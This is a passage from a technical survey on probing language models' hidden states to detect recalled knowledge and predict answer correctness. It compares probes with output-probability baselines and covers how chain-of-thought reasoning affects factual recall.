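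These directions also affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined to say where LeBron James was born. When they strengthened the known-entity direction, the model gave a date of birth for an invented player, Wilson Brown, after originally declining to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

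The attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the prediction position attend more to known entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the entity was known, and strengthening the known-entity direction increased it. A familiar name thus seems to activate the recall mechanism. Obama's name would do so whether the question was about his birthplace or his profession, and a model asked for his birthplace could then produce either Honolulu, the correct answer, or Chicago, an associated hallucination. A probe that detects familiarity would give both answers a high score.

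Ferrando and colleagues found a different direction related to errors. At the end of the prompt in the chat version of Gemma 2B, it separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding refusals. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "not disclosed". So even before the response starts, the hidden states contain at least two signals that a correctness probe could use, one for familiarity and one for uncertainty.

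### Errors on facts that the model knows

A model that produces an associated hallucination may or may not also know the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers into four kinds, by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it was certain when it answered.

They tested knowledge by generating six answers to each question, one with greedy decoding and five by sampling. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. For each of the three models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about two-thirds of the answers in TriviaQA counted as known, as did about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

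They then put the known questions into different prompts. Some asked for accurate answers, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a mediocre student sitting a test. The models got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong, depending on the prompt, model and dataset. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

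To check that the first test measured knowledge, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the model's errors by shifting the output of 48 attention heads along the difference between the average outputs for correct and wrong answers. This adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right one. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of the errors on unknown ones, which supports the test's division of facts into known and unknown. The corrections on unknown facts may be lucky guesses, or facts that the model had stored but failed to produce in six attempts.

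Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes at the final answer token to separate errors on known facts from correct answers. The model knows the fact in both cases, so a probe that only detects whether it knows the fact can't separate them. Probes trained on answers from one type of prompt lost less than 5 percentage points when tested on answers from another, although the prompts often caused errors on different questions. The probes must therefore have learned something about the answer itself, or about how the model produced it.

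This counts against the strongest version of the recall account, in which hidden states reflect only whether the model draws on what it has learned, but it doesn't prove that they encode truth. The facts a model gets wrong after a change of prompt may be those it learned less well, and a probe could detect the weaker recall. Confident errors are the hardest test of that explanation, and Simhi and colleagues found them among the known facts too. A probe trained on such cases did 1–5% better than existing methods for reducing errors, on a score designed for confident errors.

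### Answers from memory and answers from the prompt

When the prompt includes a document, a correct answer may involve no recall. Ivo Brink, Alexander Boer and Dennis Ulmer trained the source probe from *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* on AttriWiki, a dataset they built so that the model had only one source for each answer.

The construction started from 20,000 Wikipedia passages and the names in them. For each name, three prompts tested whether the model could produce it without the passage. If any succeeded, the name counted as known, and GPT-4o-mini removed it from the passage so that the model had to supply it from memory. If all three failed, the name stayed in the passage, and GPT-4o-mini removed some other name so that both kinds of passage were edited. Every passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called", which the model completed.

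This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers read the hidden states at two response tokens, the first one generated and the last token of the name. Their main probe was a linear probe on a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, with the weights learned during training.

The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages the two classes. The linear probe scored 0.91–0.92 at the first response token and 0.94–0.96 at the last token of the name. With only the final layer as input, the scores fell to between 0.84 and 0.90. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65–0.68, so the wording alone partly predicts the label.

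The probe also had an accuracy of 0.92 or more on two other question sets, but these results are weaker than they look because every question in one set came with a passage that contained the answer, and no question in the other set had a passage. A probe that detected only whether a passage was present would have been right every time. AttriWiki has a similar problem, since every answer from memory concerns a name the model knew and every answer from the prompt concerns one it didn't. The researchers ran three tests that bear on these alternative explanations.

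| What the probe might detect instead | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The presence of a passage | Known facts with an unrelated passage | 92% classified as memory |
| Whether the model knows the answer | Known facts with a passage that states them | 87% classified as prompt |
| Whether the answer's words are in the prompt | An unrelated passage containing those words | Accuracy of 72% |

The results clearly rule out the first two alternatives but only partly rule out the third, because an accidental match between the answer and the passage misled the linear probe in more than a quarter of cases. A small neural network did worse on this test, with 54% accuracy, although it had slightly outscored the linear probe on AttriWiki. The 87% result is also hard to interpret, because no independent label shows which source the model used. The researchers conclude that models prefer the passage when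 both sources are available, but a probe that detected repeated words would have given the same result.

Conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory provide a more direct label. If the prompt states something false, a model that repeats it took the answer from the prompt, while a model that gives the true answer must have taken it from memory. On these questions, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77–0.81 without training on conflicts, compared with 0.64–0.76 for an earlier probe that other researchers had designed for them. Scores varied by topic, falling to 0.37 for Mistral on questions about companies.

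An answer's source helps to predict whether the answer is wrong but doesn't determine it. When the model knew the fact and the passage was unrelated, answers that the probe traced to the prompt had up to 70% more errors. When the model didn't know the fact but the passage contained it, answers that the probe traced to memory had about 30% more errors.

A source probe can help measure activated knowledge by flagging correct answers that the model copied. It can't replace a measure of recall, because it has only two classes and a blind guess belongs to neither. If the probe classifies such a guess as coming from memory, the label doesn't indicate how much the model knew.

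### The Parametric Knowledge Score

The Parametric Knowledge Score, the untrained measure of how far an MLP changes the model's next-token probabilities, comes from *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities just before and just after the MLP. This divergence is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average. The score for a response is the average over its tokens.

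Suppose only two answers are possible, and before the MLP the model gives "Oasis" and "The Smiths" a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence is the same, about 0.10, whether the MLP raises "Oasis" or "The Smiths" to 0.9. The score measures how far the MLP moved the prediction, regardless of whether it moved towards the truth.

Sun and colleagues applied it to responses that Llama 2 7B had written from accurate and relevant documents. Human annotators had checked the responses for hallucinations, meaning statements that the documents did not support or that contradicted them. Responses with hallucinations scored higher on average, especially in the later layers. They scored lower on a companion measure of how closely the response follows the parts of the document that the model attends to. Sun and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations occur when the MLPs add too much stored knowledge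 and the model loses information from the document. They describe both measures as proxies that may not be exact.

*LLM Microscope* starts from the opposite expectation for questions without a document, that a model should be more likely to answer correctly the more stored knowledge it uses. The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from the scores at every layer whether an answer was right. The AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.77 for six models on TriviaQA, but only 0.54 to 0.56 for the five models tested on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

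Random forests trained on the hidden state at the first response token, using each model's best layer, scored 0.62–0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.58–0.74 on MMLU. The Parametric Knowledge Score did better than the hidden state for five of the six models on TriviaQA but worse for every model on MMLU. Features of the probabilities the output layer gives at each depth, such as their entropy and the rank of the chosen word, did better than the Parametric Knowledge Score throughout, scoring 0.75–0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71–0.94 on MMLU.

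The researchers also subtracted a rescaled Parametric Knowledge Score from the companion measure for documents. In 79% of cases, averaged over four models, the resulting score was higher for a correct passage than for one with the answer changed. Both passages were in the prompt, so a score that measured only the source of the answer would not have separated them. The resulting score probably reflected the conflict between the altered passage and what the model had stored.

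If the score measures the use of stored knowledge, it could be linked with errors in *ReDeEP* and still be expected to accompany correct answers in *LLM Microscope*, because relying on memory is a mistake when a good document is available but necessary when there is none. The expected link with correct answers still needs a direct test. A random forest can treat a high score at one layer and a low score at another as signs of a correct answer, so its AUROC does not show that correct answers had higher scores overall.

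## What the probe adds to the model's probabilities and the visible text

A model's output probabilities and the words of its answer both carry some information about whether the answer is right. A probe on the hidden states may be recovering only that information. To find out whether the hidden states hold more, researchers compare the probe with scores that need no access to the model's internals.

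### The case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison on about 1,700 factual questions, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, then scored the answers with a linear probe and with three external scores, which use only output probabilities:

- **Likelihood** is the probability that the model generates the answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
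- **Length-normalised likelihood** is the geometric mean of those token probabilities, which stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long.
- **P(True)** comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is the probability of A when A and B are the only options.

The comparison used K, the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over P(True), the best external score in every combination, was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

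The scores can differ, as they do on the question about the Volvo B58 bus. Gemma usually answered "BMW", a company that makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Label | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | correct | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | incorrect | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | incorrect | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
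| BMW | incorrect | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | incorrect | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added it by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that the model had never sampled a correct answer in any wording and had given the reference answer a probability below 1%.

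Luck explains few of these cases. With five wrong candidates, a random score would rank the right answer first one time in six. But the labelling counts imply that the questions about spouses had, on average, more than 200 distinct candidates each.

A more serious concern is that the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. Training could not improve the K of a single external score by rescaling it, because K depends only on the order of the answers. But training could combine several external scores or learn from the wording of the answers.

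The correct and incorrect training examples did differ in ways that might show in their wording. Every correct example matched the reference answer exactly, while the incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling, which produces odder text. A probe that learned to prefer the style of reference answers would have an advantage on the reference answers that the researchers added by hand. The prompt for Llama and Mistral also included an instruction to output "None" if they could not answer, and a trained probe could learn to rank "None" last. Gemma's prompt had no such instruction and Gemma showed the largest gap, so the "None" answers cannot be the main explanation. Training a classifier on the text of the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from style.

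### Choosing among sampled answers

If a probe can identify correct answers that the model rarely gives, it should be able to pick them out of a set of samples. In the 30-sample experiment by Orgad and colleagues, the probe read the last exact answer token. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA:

| Pattern of the 30 answers | Greedy answer | Random sample | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
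|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, but right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Right and wrong about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

For example, Mistral named Caerleon 29 times out of 30 when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The probe chose the remaining answer, Blaenavon, which was correct.

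The most striking result, the rise from 11% to 53%, is weaker evidence than it looks. A score that ignored how often each answer came up and chose at random between Caerleon and Blaenavon would be right half the time, even though Blaenavon made up only one sample in 30. The results for the other two groups of difficult questions are more convincing. When there were two competing answers, the probe was right 78% of the time, while a random choice would be right about half the time. When there were more than ten different answers, a random choice would rarely be right.

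The benefit also depended on the model. For the base version of Mistral 7B, choosing answers with the probe gave 62% accuracy overall on TriviaQA, compared with 63% for greedy decoding and 65% for choosing the most frequent answer.

Orgad and colleagues did not test choosing answers by output probability in this experiment, so it cannot show that the hidden states held information the outputs lacked. Gekhman and colleagues did test this, using three models. On average, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, the most likely of the 1,000 sampled answers on 22.3%, and the probe's choice among them on 23.7%. When they added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. The probe's large advantage in K therefore raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over choosing by likelihood, partly because the models often failed to sample a correct answer.

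### A correct verdict behind a bad threshold

Outputs can also contain more information than the model's answers suggest. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to say in one word whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. They wrote 30 proof structures in each of 20 subject areas, which gave 600 sets of premises. Each set appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as an added negation.

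Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES in all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES every time when the researchers reversed the order of the options in the prompt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the answer token still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers always tested the probe on a proof structure they had left out of its training. The probe could not have separated the conclusions using the answer token alone, because that token was always YES.

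The logit margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A model that must choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin had an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe or any training. Most of the information had therefore reached the output logits, but the model's answers did not show it.

Four invented margins show how this can happen:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 3 | Corrected answer |
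|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | 1.1 | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES | −0.4 | NO |
| Invalid | 1.9 | YES | −1.1 | NO |

The margins rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, so their AUROC is 1.0. But all four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES each time. Subtracting 3 from each margin raises accuracy from 50% to 100% without changing the order.

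In the experiment, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted one number, about 2.9, to subtract from the margin. On structures they had not used for fitting, this raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Accuracy could not reach 100% because the margins for valid and invalid conclusions overlapped. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 82%.

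The larger Qwen3 models did not need this correction when they had to choose between YES and NO:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when forced to choose | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For the 4B and 8B models, the probe used the last prompt token. Its advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01, but the margin's AUROC was already 0.98, which left little room for improvement. The probe was still right in 63% of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, so it had some information that the model's answers lacked.

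### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers reveal nothing about the right verdict, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three situations:

| Situation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Use the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Also low | None of these |

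Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic task was mostly miscalibration, with a small part due to information in its hidden states that its output did not show. But a low probe score does not prove that information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that the network has stored in another form.

The margin can also be reversed. When the researchers made the model answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. It ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, and moving the threshold cannot fix that.

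Some false conclusions in the logic task sound wrong even without the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.82, so they built a spatial task without such cues. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and then two units up, and proposes a final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of a different path with the same number of moves. True and false positions are therefore equally common, and a probe given only the proposed position scored 0.500.

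Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin and the probe both did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.58. On paths of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe.

The short paths complicate the paper's main conclusion that most of the supposed hidden knowledge is already in the logits. On these paths, the probe's advantage was 0.12, larger than on the logic task, even though the surface cues were gone. When a small model had only partly worked out the answer, its hidden states contained noticeably more information than its margin did.

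### Whether a threshold explains hidden knowledge

The threshold problem does not invalidate the result of Gekhman and colleagues, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged. Their P(True) score also ranks answers in the same order as a logit margin. When A and B are the only options, the probability of A is the sigmoid of the logit for A minus the logit for B, and the sigmoid preserves order. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore, in effect, already compared their probe with a margin, and the probe ranked the answers better.

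A bias that differs between answers could lower K. For example, if a model is biased toward famous companies, it may give "BMW" a higher P(True) than its knowledge warrants, and no single threshold would correct this.

The tasks also differ. Villuri and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt, so they measured reasoning about supplied text, while Gekhman and colleagues measured recall from the weights. The larger models' margins were close to perfect in the logic task, but models often could not produce the answer at all in the recall task, so a probe had far more room to improve on the outputs there.

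A probe's apparent advantage also depends on whether the researchers calculated the output score properly. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a software library that calculated P(True) from the probability of the word "True" when the model was actually replying with an option label. On 500 TriviaQA questions, the library's score for Qwen3 models averaged −0.01 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Using the label the model actually wrote raised the average to 0.76. A probe compared with the faulty score would have appeared to reveal a great deal of hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this error by using the probabilities of the labels their prompt offered.

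The choice of output score matters too. Armstrong and colleagues found that their correctness direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than length-normalised likelihood on factual benchmarks. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, where choosing answers by the direction instead of by likelihood raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 29% to 80%.

Gekhman and colleagues found that length-normalised likelihood performed worse than P(True) in every comparison, so a weak baseline may explain part of this advantage. True and false options in TruthfulQA may also differ in style, and a comparison with output probabilities cannot rule this out. The paper's new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests a smaller advantage than these figures do.

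### What the answer's text gives away

Villuri and colleagues also tested the more usual setting, in which the model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They asked models to write conclusions from premises, and two other language models judged the conclusions. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on ten features describing the length, format and completeness of the visible answer.

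On new proof structures, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 for the 4B model's answers under the strict definition of correctness, while the hidden-state probe had 0.82. Combining the two gave no improvement. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the form of an answer was enough to identify most failures. The hidden states must also reflect length and completeness to some extent, so the probe probably scored lower because it learned these features less reliably from thousands of numbers than the classifier did from ten.

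Inaccurate labels made the problem worse. When the researchers first labelled answers by keyword overlap with the reference, 15.7% counted as correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword overlap is a property of the text, so a probe that detects wording can predict it without any information about truth. Testing on new structures does not reveal the error, because the labels for those structures have the same flaw.

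These results come from models that often wrote malformed answers. Length and format are much less useful for determining whether "Hartford" or "New Haven" is the capital of Connecticut. For short factual answers, the greater risk is that a probe learns which names tend to be correct.

A text encoder is a stronger baseline than a list of features. It is a separate model that converts text into a list of numbers, and researchers can train the same kind of classifier on those numbers without changing the encoder. On the logic task, such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.96 for the probe. A simpler baseline, the word overlap between conclusion and premises, reached 0.76, so this particular encoder was not a demanding test.

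Larger encoders are harder for a probe to outperform, partly because they have learned facts of their own. If an encoder with billions of parameters predicts that "Hartford" is correct, it may be using its own knowledge of state capitals. A probe that only matches such an encoder could still be detecting knowledge in the model under study, but its score does not prove that it is. Comparing the probe with both a small and a large encoder is more informative than using either alone, since the small one mainly tests for cues in the wording and the large one tests whether the signal is specific to the model.

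A benchmark can also leak the label through the prompt. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six collections of correct and hallucinated answers. In the setup they criticise, four of these put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of the four, HaluEval, a simple measure of how closely a response's wording matched the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98. This measure needs the reference answer, so it is not a usable detector, but it shows that comparing texts was enough to recover the labels.

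On HaluBench, whose prompts do not contain the answer, the same measure was at chance. Two supervised probes on hidden states, including Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, reached 0.91. Methods that used no labels were close to chance. Matching wording therefore does not explain everything that probes detect. On RAGTruth, where responses were labeled by whether source documents supported them, none of the 22 methods scored above 0.57.

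### Control tasks

Text baselines test where a probe's information comes from, but a probe may also have so many adjustable weights that it can learn almost any labelling. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test for this. They gave each distinct word a random label, kept that label the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

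A version for factual questions could randomly assign each answer a label, such as positive for "Oasis" and negative for "Blur", and keep that label wherever the answer appears. If the probe reproduced these labels on new questions, that would show it can memorise answers. This check would be useful for two of the relations that Gekhman and colleagues used, manufacturer and record label, because the same company can be the right answer to many questions. Testing the probe only on answers that never appeared in its training data prevents it from relying on memorised answers.

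Villuri and colleagues argue that a correctness probe needs a stricter comparison than a task with random labels. A probe can do badly on random labels and still predict the real ones from the length of the answer or the difficulty of the question.

### Easy and hard questions

A probe can predict errors without assessing the answer if it can identify hard questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) lists several ways this can happen. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the subject of the question predicts the error rate. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Incomplete reference answers can also make errors predictable. If a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to this type of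 question are often marked wrong.

One test is to predict a model's errors from another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of the question to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. The probes used hidden states from the model itself, from one of the other two, or from a large text encoder. On ordinary test sets, a model's own hidden states were generally no better than the best alternative.

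This does not prove that the models lack private information about their own knowledge. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that predicted Llama's correctness perfectly would therefore be right about Qwen on about 80% of the questions, without any access to Qwen, and wrong on the roughly 20% where the two models differed.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, as expected if it came from recalling facts. There was no advantage on mathematics problems. The method would also suit response tokens, since both models could process the same answer,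 but they probed only the question.

K and the within-question AUROC in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) both compare answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot affect them. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 50% on the within-question AUROC. Among the detectors that score individual responses, one dropped noticeably more than the others on TruthfulQA when answers were compared only within questions, which suggests that much of its original score came from differences between questions. On another dataset, the original and within-question measures gave similar results for every detector.

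In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

### The minimum baselines

Each of these alternative explanations calls for its own comparison:

| Alternative explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The wording reveals the label | A classifier trained on the answer's text, and another trained on the question and answer together |
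| The probe detects easy questions | Right and wrong answers to the same question |
| The output already contains the information | Likelihood and P(True), or the logit margin, with the same training data and a fitted threshold if the result is an accuracy |
| The probe has memorised answers | Random labels, or a test on answers absent from training |

To claim that a probe on response tokens measures activated knowledge, a study needs at least the text and same-question comparisons. Without them, the probe could score well because an answer is well formed or a question is easy. If answers repeat between the training and test data, the study also needs the test for memorised answers.

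A probe must outperform the model's output probabilities to support a claim of hidden knowledge, because hidden knowledge is knowledge that the outputs don't fully reflect. Activated knowledge can appear in the outputs too. If a model recalls that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut and uses the fact to answer, both the probability of "Hartford" and the probe's score should rise. A probe that only matches the logit margin may therefore still be a valid measure of activated knowledge, but researchers could get the same information from the margin.

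By this standard, Gekhman and colleagues have good evidence that their probe added information beyond the external scores they tested, and they compared answers to the same question. They did not compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text, so we still don't know how much of its advantage comes from stored facts.

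## How the probe score changes as a response is written

A probe can score every token of a response, so a researcher can follow the score as the model writes. In a one-line answer, the main change is a peak at the exact answer tokens. But many models now write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. What the model recalls can change during this reasoning, because every token it writes becomes input for the next one.

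### How earlier text can help recall

Suppose someone asks who sang for the band that first played at the Boardwalk club. To answer immediately, the model has to get from the club to Oasis and from Oasis to Liam Gallagher in a single pass through its layers. Each hidden state depends only on the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. If the model writes "Oasis" first, the name becomes input to the first layer, and the early layers can then gather facts about Oasis as they would for a subject in the prompt.

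Extra tokens might help even if they mean nothing. Each one adds another set of hidden states, and later tokens can attend to whatever the model computed there. But fixed filler text only adds room for parallel computation, because it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first the way a word chosen by the model can.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects on factual questions, using Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. All three can answer with reasoning on or off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, and so the same stored knowledge. The questions were the 1,000 in SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult test, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about four relations with many possible answers.

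Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n samples are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 right answers among 100 samples, pass@1 is 0.02, pass@10 is 0.19 and pass@50 is 0.75. A rise in pass@1 may only mean that the model gives an answer more often than before. A rise at large k means that it finds answers it would otherwise almost never give.

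Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k, and a model that lists candidates while it reasons may guess more widely. But guessing can't easily explain the gains on EntityQuestions, because its relations have many possible answers.

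Breaking a complex question into steps doesn't explain the gains either. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified ask for a single fact, and the complex ones did not clearly benefit more, though there were too few to compare precisely.

### Filler, recalled facts and false facts

To test the effect of computation alone, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and had the model answer again. Single-attempt accuracy was 0.206 without reasoning and 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and 0.457 and 0.554 on EntityQuestions. The full-length filler also beat a single copy of the sentence, so the benefit did not come only from being in reasoning mode.

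On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined from 4,096 onwards. No amount of filler matched real reasoning over the whole range of k, but it came close on a single attempt. In another table in the paper, ordinary reasoning has accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets. If those figures are comparable, filler accounted for most of the gain in pass@1, and the content of the reasoning mattered mainly for answers that take many attempts to find.

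The researchers then tested the effect of the reasoning's content. They extracted the facts in Gemini's reasoning and deleted any that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the answer Gemini went on to give. Gemini answered again with this list in place of its reasoning, or with reasoning off and the list in the prompt. In both cases, it did much better with the facts than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, it did as well with the list in place of its reasoning as with the full reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming.

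In one case, the researchers asked Gemini for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave Gemini the list without the statement about the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

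The filter was deliberately light, because removing every mention of the answer would also have removed ordinary recalled facts. The correct name could still appear in a fact that didn't connect it to the question, and some of the benefit may come from having that name in a short list.

Recalled facts can also be false. The researchers sampled 100 chains of thought per question and checked each stated fact with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

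Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate without them, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 on the two sets. They attribute a slope below 1 to harm from false facts. But a rate could come from as few as 10 chains, and random error in the rates without false facts lowers the slope even when the true rates are equal.

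A simulated selection test gives better support. Choosing chains that stated facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. But a false fact may result from poor recall on that attempt rather than cause the wrong answer.

All these experiments show that access to stored facts can improve while a model writes. They measured answers, not hidden states, so they don't show that a probe's score would rise at the same time.

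### Active neurons and the knowledge probe

Yang, Zhao and Li (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, counted active neurons (the individual units of the MLPs) in Gemma 2 and Llama 2 models. Prompts that asked for a chain of thought activated a broader set of neurons in the final layers than ordinary prompts did. The researchers took this as a sign of "more extensive knowledge retrieval", by which they meant retrieval of anything learned in pre-training, not only facts.

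A follow-up by the same lead authors, *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), complicates that interpretation. It counts a neuron as active if its output is above zero and averages the number of active neurons over the tokens of each response. For Llama 3.1 70B on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the average fell from about 820,000 to about 790,000 with a chain of thought. In the later layers, the direction depended on the task, with the count rising on Coin Flip and falling on Bamboogle.

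The results on those two tasks are the opposite of what a measure of recalled facts would be expected to give. In Coin Flip, the model has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, which requires no stored facts about the world. In Bamboogle, it answers questions such as which of two people lived longer, which requires recalling both ages.

Neuron counts can't isolate relevant knowledge because neurons also handle grammar, arithmetic and the format of the answer. The averages also cover different text, since a response to an ordinary prompt is mostly the answer, while a chain of thought is full of numbers, conjunctions and intermediate results.

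*GRADE* (2026) uses the model's gradients to calculate, at each layer, the ratio of the knowledge a question requires to the knowledge the model activates. It then trains a probe on the ratios from all the layers to predict whether most of the model's sampled answers to the question are correct. Activated knowledge is therefore part of the probe's input, not its label.

In *Exploring Layer Activation Dynamic of CoT via Knowledge Probe*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models solve mathematics and physics problems in three labelled stages: extracting keywords, stating a theorem and carrying out the computation. They used "theorem probing" to examine how the hidden states encode the theorem's content. Despite the paper's title, this does not score correctness or the amount of knowledge in use.

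They found the theorem's meaning in the middle-to-late layers, and it spread from there in two stages. They also blocked attention to trace how the model put values into the formula. The first value came mainly through the last token, while later values depended increasingly on other tokens. A probe on the last token alone could therefore miss some of what a model uses late in a solution.

### Predicting the outcome early

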